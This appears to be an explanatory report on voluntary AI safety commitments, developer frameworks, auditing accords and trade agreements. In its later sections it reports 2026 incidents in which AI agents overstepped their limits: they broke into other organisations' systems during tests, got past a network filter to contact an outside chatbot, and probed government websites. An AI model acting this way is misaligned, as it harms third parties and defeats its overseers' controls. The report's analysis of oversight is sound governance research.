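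It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the text does not name an assessor. Companies need only explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, academics or the public in checking. The text has no complaint procedure or exit clause. A company may change its approach if it announces the change and gives reasons, so formal withdrawal is largely unnecessary. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

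### How the developers' frameworks compare with risk standards

Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the international risk-management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. The companies' frameworks were more specific about frontier AI. They listed dangers, set capability thresholds and specified when developers would run tests. Some also provided for incident reports or outside testing, which general risk standards rarely mention.

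The international standards were stronger than the developers' frameworks on how to reason about risk. They treat risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, a connection the frameworks often leave unstated. For example, a company might label a model "high" for both biological and cyber capability. If the biological rating corresponds to a 1% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the cyber rating corresponds to a 10% yearly chance of 100 deaths, the expected toll is 10. A reader of the framework could not tell that the first risk is ten times the second.

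Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI require developers to justify their thresholds, link them to severity and likelihood, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. They also want senior management to have final responsibility, with a separate body to oversee it. Most frameworks left unclear whether the people in charge of safety would have enough staff and money, a point the international standards stress.

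Combining the two approaches would probably improve both, but standards would still change more slowly than developers' frameworks. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while a developer can rewrite its framework at any time. This lets developers respond quickly to new dangers, but it also lets them loosen limits they find inconvenient.

### The G7 code and its reports

In 2023, through the Hiroshima Process, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the code's reporting system. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) reports that companies answer questions about topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. It names 13 companies that promised early reports,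 seven of them Japanese.

Nineteen organisations submitted the first reports, according to OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. In May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter version, aimed partly at small and medium-sized companies, and said that more than 50 companies had pledged to report (OECD, 2026). Companies that have pledged may not have reported yet, and a system designed for small firms that use AI will attract many participants that have no frontier models.

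Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list if it has not reported for over a year, has knowingly given false information, or has acted contrary to its report. The rules don't explain how anyone would discover false information or contrary conduct, or how an outsider could bring it to the OECD's attention. Because listing is not a certificate of compliance, a company that stops reporting loses only its place on the list, though that may matter to firms that want to impress customers or governments.

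### The network of AI institutes

In November 2024, government bodies that test AI or promote its safety formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model together that month to see whether they could get comparable results.

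In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

The network has since produced something close to a technical standard. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and keep records. It also covers capability elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance before judging what it can do. A model that fails a question once may look harmless, even though a determined user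 who tries 50 times with better tools gets an answer. Evaluators who make different efforts will reach different conclusions about the same model, so common guidance could make the developers' own thresholds more meaningful. But the network only advises evaluators and cannot make a developer submit a model.

### The European code, voluntary with a law behind it

Thirteen independent experts drew up the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but any company that sells such models in the EU must obey the AI Act, and signing gives it an accepted way to show that it does. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

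The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). None of the Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments is on the list.

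An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight are no longer on it and one is new, and the European Commission doesn't explain the changes. None of the eight is a well-known developer of frontier models. A company that leaves must still prove by other means that it complies with the Act, so it gains much less than it would by leaving a purely voluntary standard.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The office sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model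 itself.

Outsiders can also contact the office through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Checking still depends heavily on what developers report about themselves. Campaigners and researchers complained about this in an open letter and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

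| Instrument | Author | Adherents | Who checks? | Can anyone complain? | How does a party leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | No public list | Certifiers, if a company hires one | A customer, if its contract requires the standard | Stops using it |
| F.748.44 | ITU | No public list | Nobody yet | No procedure | Stops using it |
| Seoul commitments | Companies and two host governments | 20 companies | Mainly the companies themselves | No procedure | No exit clause |
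| Hiroshima code | G7, with OECD reporting | More than 50 companies pledged to report | OECD, for completeness only | No stated procedure | Stops reporting |
| Network guidance | Ten members' AI institutes | Evaluators who choose to use it | Nobody | No known procedure | Stops using it |
| EU code | Independent experts | 21 companies in full, xAI in part | EU AI Office | Yes, to the AI Office | Proves compliance with the law another way |

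### What 2026 added

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced another set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Indian developers were among the companies that made them, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The companies promised to help measure how people use AI in the economy and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these safety commitments, but they contain no threshold for dangerous capabilities. Testing in more languages might still expose safeguards that work only in English. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) traces how the summits have changed since the first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, which focused on existential risk.

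The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, days after its 40-member scientific panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. The UN also launched a commission of heads of state, UN leaders and company executives to widen access to AI and build trust. Stokel-Walker reports that the commission cannot make rules and that neither the American nor the Chinese government belongs to it. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said at the summit that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

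The White House accord, a national pledge that leading American developers signed in September, sets some of the most concrete deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An external auditor would be a firmer check than the Seoul text requires, although each company will hire its own auditor.

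## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

The White House obtained a set of voluntary safety commitments from AI companies before the accord of September 2026. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

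### How the companies scored on the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept to the original wording. The commitment on model weights became three questions: whether a company described its cybersecurity for the weights, had a programme to detect threats from insiders, and allowed access only to staff who needed it. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications contained enough evidence.

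The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%), though Apple had only five months to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may not explain the gap, since the six include the largest developers, and some of the promises hardly applied to companies that mostly use other firms' models.

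| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Average of 92%, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Pay outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%; eleven companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with governments | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
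| Help citizens understand the technology | No company |

A company advertises its models by reporting what they can do, so the perfect score in the first row doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties that require little. The scores in the second row make the companies look better than they should because eight of them made no audio or image models and got full marks by default, which was worth up to 4 of the 30 points.

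The score for protecting weights, on the other hand, may be too low. Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, since a theft would lose them their most valuable product, and publishing details of their defences could help a thief. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some companies may therefore have kept the promise privately. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed two of the three security practices, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

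### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included one publicly checkable promise, to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025. An early version of METR's list, apparently from about that time, includes frameworks from 11 of the 20 companies. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and the other seven had published nothing. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. These included Meta and xAI, which had both published documents, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

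Ten months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) added only Nvidia to the total. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the eight companies without a framework included all three Chinese signatories. Two of the eight, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in mid-2026. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU code, which requires it to give a framework to the AI Office.

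Twelve of the 20 companies that promised to publish a safety framework have done so, a compliance rate of 60%. The rate would probably be much higher if weighted by how many people use each company's models, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all published one. The rate excludes developers that never made the promise, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which has published a framework.

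A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the industry's youth only partly explains the low scores. All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

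The frameworks' vagueness is a bigger obstacle to measuring compliance than their low scores. Most companies say they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate". If a company's model helps someone plan a cyberattack, and the company considers a pause but decides against it, it has still kept its commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

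### The ratings of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a regular report card. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The failing grades went to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three companies' averages as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

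The experts graded each company against their own view of adequate safety, not against its promises, so a company that promised little and kept its word would still fail. More relevantly, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

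The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because the company tested broadly and worked with outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its ratings don't cover that summer's events, including a test a few weeks later in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can usually change the text of an inconvenient promise before breaking it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, both of which changed during the study.

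| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold was AI research speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is a substantial speed-up from "historical rates" |
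| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |

Neither company clearly explained the changes. Each may have found its first version impractical, and its staff may work exactly as before. But it would now be harder to show that Google DeepMind had ignored its threshold for AI research, because the text no longer contains a number.

In 2025, OpenAI added an explicit clause about competitors to its safety framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than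 the competitor's. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among leading developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

The four conditions are stricter than a simple right to follow competitors, but they could still allow a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards of 5. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 6 and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once criminals can use the competitor's model, a second model with slightly better safeguards may add little danger. Google DeepMind's later framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what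 competitors have already released. If several companies reason this way, each reduction makes the next one easier to justify.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set safety levels that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

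The main reason given in the policy is a collective action problem, much like the tariff game. If one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's announcement (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. On biological weapons, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. The announcement also said that American politics had turned against regulation and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. A statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, more bluntly cited "heightened competition".

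Whether the change broke a promise depends on how one reads the old policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments convincing. Anthropic also promised in the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) to hold back a model without sufficient safeguards, with no exception for what competitors do, which complicates the defence. But those commitments also allow changes that a company explains publicly, and Anthropic explained this one at length.

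So Anthropic probably complied with the letter of both texts, but its promise is weaker. The new policy is easier to check in other respects. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and it will publicly grade its progress towards safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It has also promised to follow some of the stricter measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Conditional promises like this can support cooperation in a repeated game, but only if each company can see what the others do, and the studies above found that outsiders often can't see what a company does.

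Frequent revision makes it harder to tell whether a developer kept its commitments, because anyone checking a decision must first establish which version of the policy applied that day. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions issued between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. The number of versions doesn't show whether the later ones are weaker.

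New laws may discourage companies from making firm promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though lawyers don't yet know what counts as a violation. A company can reduce that risk by promising less, or by keeping the document the law requires separate from its voluntary policy. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties in California and the EU, while its older framework covers practices that go beyond the law. The companies may have separated the documents only for clarity, but the voluntary ones could now be harder to enforce.

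The same laws are also a success for the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the EU then required such documents. Legislators could do this partly because several companies had already shown that writing them was practical.

### Which safeguards and pauses followed from earlier promises?

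Anthropic's old policy provides the clearest example of a promise that changed conduct. It required stronger safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and switched them on for the relevant models in May 2025, even though it was unsure whether those models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build these filters, and that their cost was reasonable. Before reaching the levels at which compliance would have been much more expensive, the company dropped its promise to pause.

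In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

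OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended that training run and paused all other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

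In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The Critical level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the framework influenced the decision. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet worked out what to do at that level. OpenAI had promised to watch for the risk, but it seems to have decided much of its response only when the risk arose.

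The other pauses look more like reactions to incidents. Publicity probably contributed to the first of them, since Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Publicity explains the September pause less well, because the filter failure happened inside OpenAI's training and OpenAI reported it itself. Regulation may also have mattered, since the EU's AI Office had gained its enforcement powers in August. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each reason mattered.

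The pauses also show that a company may stop work without having promised to. Anthropic paused its training environments six months after removing the pause commitment from its policy. But the companies chose when to stop and resume, and they were responding to agents that had already escaped their controls. The old commitment was meant to stop a company before its models became too dangerous for its safeguards.

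After the incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within it, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators with access to internal tests could answer many of the questions that public documents leave open, depending on what they are allowed to see and publish. Altman's pledge resembles the conditional promises in the companies' policies, except that here one company followed another towards a stricter practice.

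### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All the companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

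Under the accord, each company agrees to four layers of control. It monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or otherwise accessing systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company corrects any problems.

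The part about unintended access addresses the kind of incident that had just happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. The auditor and the board committee also fill a gap in the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Until they agree, one company's auditor might spend months trying to make a model break its rules while another's mainly reviews paperwork, and both companies could say they had passed an audit.

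Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain business if AI developers had to use accredited auditors, but the question is fair. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, so the public may never learn them.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to set dates, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committees' reviews.

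None of these dates had arrived when the companies met, so nobody can yet tell whether the companies have kept to them. Outsiders should be able to see in January whether each company has announced its controls and named an auditor. The task force, which Trump announced in October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, too soon to learn much from the first audits.

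## Are bilateral agreements displacing common AI safety standards?

Governments have also begun to make AI agreements with one another, often bilateral ones. Telephone carriers used similar special arrangements to get around common rules, but a Franco-German agreement also helped create the common GSM standard. No bilateral agreement is known to have displaced a common AI safety standard so far, partly because the main international standards don't set limits on dangerous capabilities and so leave little to displace.

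A bilateral agreement supports a common standard if the parties help to write the standard, use it or make it easier for others to adopt. It replaces the standard between the two parties if they follow their own terms while everyone else follows the common ones. It undercuts the standard if it makes compliance harder for a government or company that still wants to comply. Good evidence of displacement would be a case in which a government dropped a safety requirement because of a bilateral clause, or a developer used such a clause to avoid a common test.

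### Joint testing with allies and developers

On 1 April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their new AI safety institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists plans to share methods and information, consider exchanging staff, and jointly test at least one publicly accessible model. The partners also planned to make similar arrangements with other countries and to work with other governments on international standards for AI safety testing. The US Department of Commerce likewise presented the agreement as a way to align the two countries' scientific approaches.

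This agreement supports a common standard, though only as a statement of intentions. Seven months later, both countries helped form the international network of institutes. The bilateral agreement may have made that easier, but governments had also promised at the Seoul summit in May to cooperate on safety science, so the network might have formed anyway.

The two governments continued their cooperation in the Technology Prosperity Deal, signed in September 2025, which called for their institutes to work towards best practices in measuring AI models and developing standards for them. The United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea the next month. These also support common methods but are no firmer than the 2024 agreement. Washington reportedly suspended the British deal that December over trade disagreements, so cooperation on testing can depend on matters unrelated to safety.

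Governments have also made agreements with individual developers. In August 2024 the American institute arranged to get access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release, and planned to work with the British institute on feedback to the companies.

Private testing agreements probably support common testing on balance, at least when institutes share their methods. They give institutes access that no voluntary standard guarantees, and no developer seems to have used one to avoid a common test. They could still weaken the demand for a common test, because a developer can negotiate different access with each government. For example, a developer might give one institute four weeks with a model that has no safeguards, and another institute one week with the finished product. Both could report that they tested the model, but they would have learned different things,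 and an outsider who hadn't seen the terms couldn't compare the results.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but China kept the usual term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange was due by November.

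In New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had also suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

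Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

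In the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety regulations. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he is willing to agree on some rules with Xi but not with a larger group.

It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange separately from the leaders' meeting. Neither government seems to have published a testing method or a definition of a reportable incident. For now the dialogue is an agreement to talk, so it can't replace or weaken a standard. If the two governments exchange testing methods, that could support common standards, since China is not a member of the network of institutes.

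The incident channel still needs most of its rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese university's network but damaged nothing, Washington would probably have to report it under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's.

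Other countries would have no say in setting the threshold and might get no warning. Australia, for instance, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A channel between the United States and China would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

### Standards clauses in American trade agreements

The US trade agreements of 2025 and 2026 are more specific. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, reproduces clauses from ten of them in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures. Most require the partner to admit, without further conformity checks, American goods that meet certain standards.

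| Partner | Main commitment on standards |
|---|---|
| Argentina, Cambodia, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia | Admit American goods that meet applicable American or international standards |
| Bangladesh | The same, if a government or internationally accredited laboratory has certified the goods |
| Ecuador, Taiwan | Admit American goods that meet American standards aligned with international ones |
| El Salvador | Use only the WTO committee's criteria to decide which standards are international |
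| Guatemala | Mainly, avoid using technical rules as disguised barriers to trade |

For ordinary goods, the commitment in the first row can replace a common standard between two countries. Suppose an international standard requires a factory robot to stop within half a second when someone comes near, while the American standard allows a full second. Malaysia would apparently have to admit an American robot that met only the American standard, but it could require a German robot to meet the international one. The agreements with Ecuador and Taiwan leave less room for this.

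A committee of WTO members has agreed on criteria for who can write an international standard, and El Salvador's clause bars the country from adding its own. It can't reject a standard because the body that wrote it is based in the United States, is private or admits participants other than national delegations. Britain has committed to less. It and the United States intend to discuss the criteria and to agree, in selected sectors, which of each other's standards bodies meet recognised international principles.

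Under such clauses, ISO, the IEC and the ITU have no automatic priority over private bodies. An American industry group could therefore write a safety test for AI-controlled robots and, if it met the WTO criteria, have the test recognised as international in El Salvador. This might produce useful standards sooner, because the official bodies work slowly, but it might also leave regulators with two international standards, one stricter than the other.

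Some clauses support common standards. Eight of the ten partners promised to use relevant international standards, where appropriate, when they make regulations. India agreed to decide within six months of its agreement taking effect whether American or international standards are acceptable for American exports in certain sectors.

### Do the trade clauses reach AI safety?

The commitments to admit American products cover goods, such as a robot, a server or a medical device that contains AI. CCIA considers the commitments relevant to AI-enabled hardware, cloud infrastructure and connected devices. But a frontier model that runs in an American data centre and is used over the internet in Malaysia is normally a service, so Malaysia's promise to accept American standards for goods would not require it to accept an American safety test for that model.

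The digital trade sections in the main articles of Malaysia's and Indonesia's agreements do not mention AI, but two provisions could affect its regulation. Malaysia signed in October 2025, and its trade ministry, MITI, publishes the text as *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*. Indonesia signed in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, and the text is in WTI's *Indonesia* (2026).

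Article 3.2 of each agreement bars Indonesia and Malaysia from discriminating against American digital services. Suppose Indonesia required safety tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule would treat all developers alike, but the US government might still call it discriminatory if most models above the threshold were American. The Malaysian article has a footnote confirming the country's right to regulate in the public interest, but the Indonesian article does not.

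Article 3.4 limits what a government can demand from an American company as a condition of doing business. Neither country may require access to a particular technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge, but a regulator can still demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection.

A law could require every developer to let government testers examine a model's weights before launch. The weights are probably proprietary technology, and the access would be a condition of doing business. The exception for inspections might not apply, because it mentions source code and algorithms but not weights, and because the law would cover every model instead of a specific case. A government would face less legal risk if it tested models through the same interface as ordinary customers, though testers would learn less. Malaysia has other exceptions,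 including one for software used in critical infrastructure.

On this reading, Article 3.4 could undercut a future standard that required deep access to models before release. The conflict is only a possibility, because neither country appears to have such a requirement, and a tribunal or the two governments might interpret the article more narrowly.

The agreements also have a form of enforcement that common AI standards lack. A government that believes its partner has broken a promise should consult the partner when practicable, and can then act under its own law. The agreement with Bangladesh allows the United States to reimpose tariffs if consultations fail. Unlike in the Mexican telephone case, no independent panel has to confirm the breach. A government would have a strong financial reason to keep one of these trade commitments if it conflicted with a voluntary AI standard.

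Malaysia must also consult the United States before it makes a digital trade agreement with another country that jeopardises "essential U.S. interests". MITI describes this in its published answers to common questions as only a procedure for dialogue, which is correct for the article on digital agreements. But Article 5.3 allows the United States to terminate its whole agreement with Malaysia and restore tariffs if Malaysia makes a free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises the same interests, and talks between the two countries fail. These articles might discourage Malaysia from joining a trade agreement with China that included rules for testing AI. They should not prevent it from adopting an ISO or ITU standard, because neither article covers the work of standards bodies.

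### American trade talks and the EU's AI rules

In an August 2025 joint statement, the EU and the United States pledged to promote cooperation between their standards bodies and develop standards for the transatlantic market. They also agreed to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity. The EU reaffirmed that American testing bodies can qualify to check radio equipment against European requirements.

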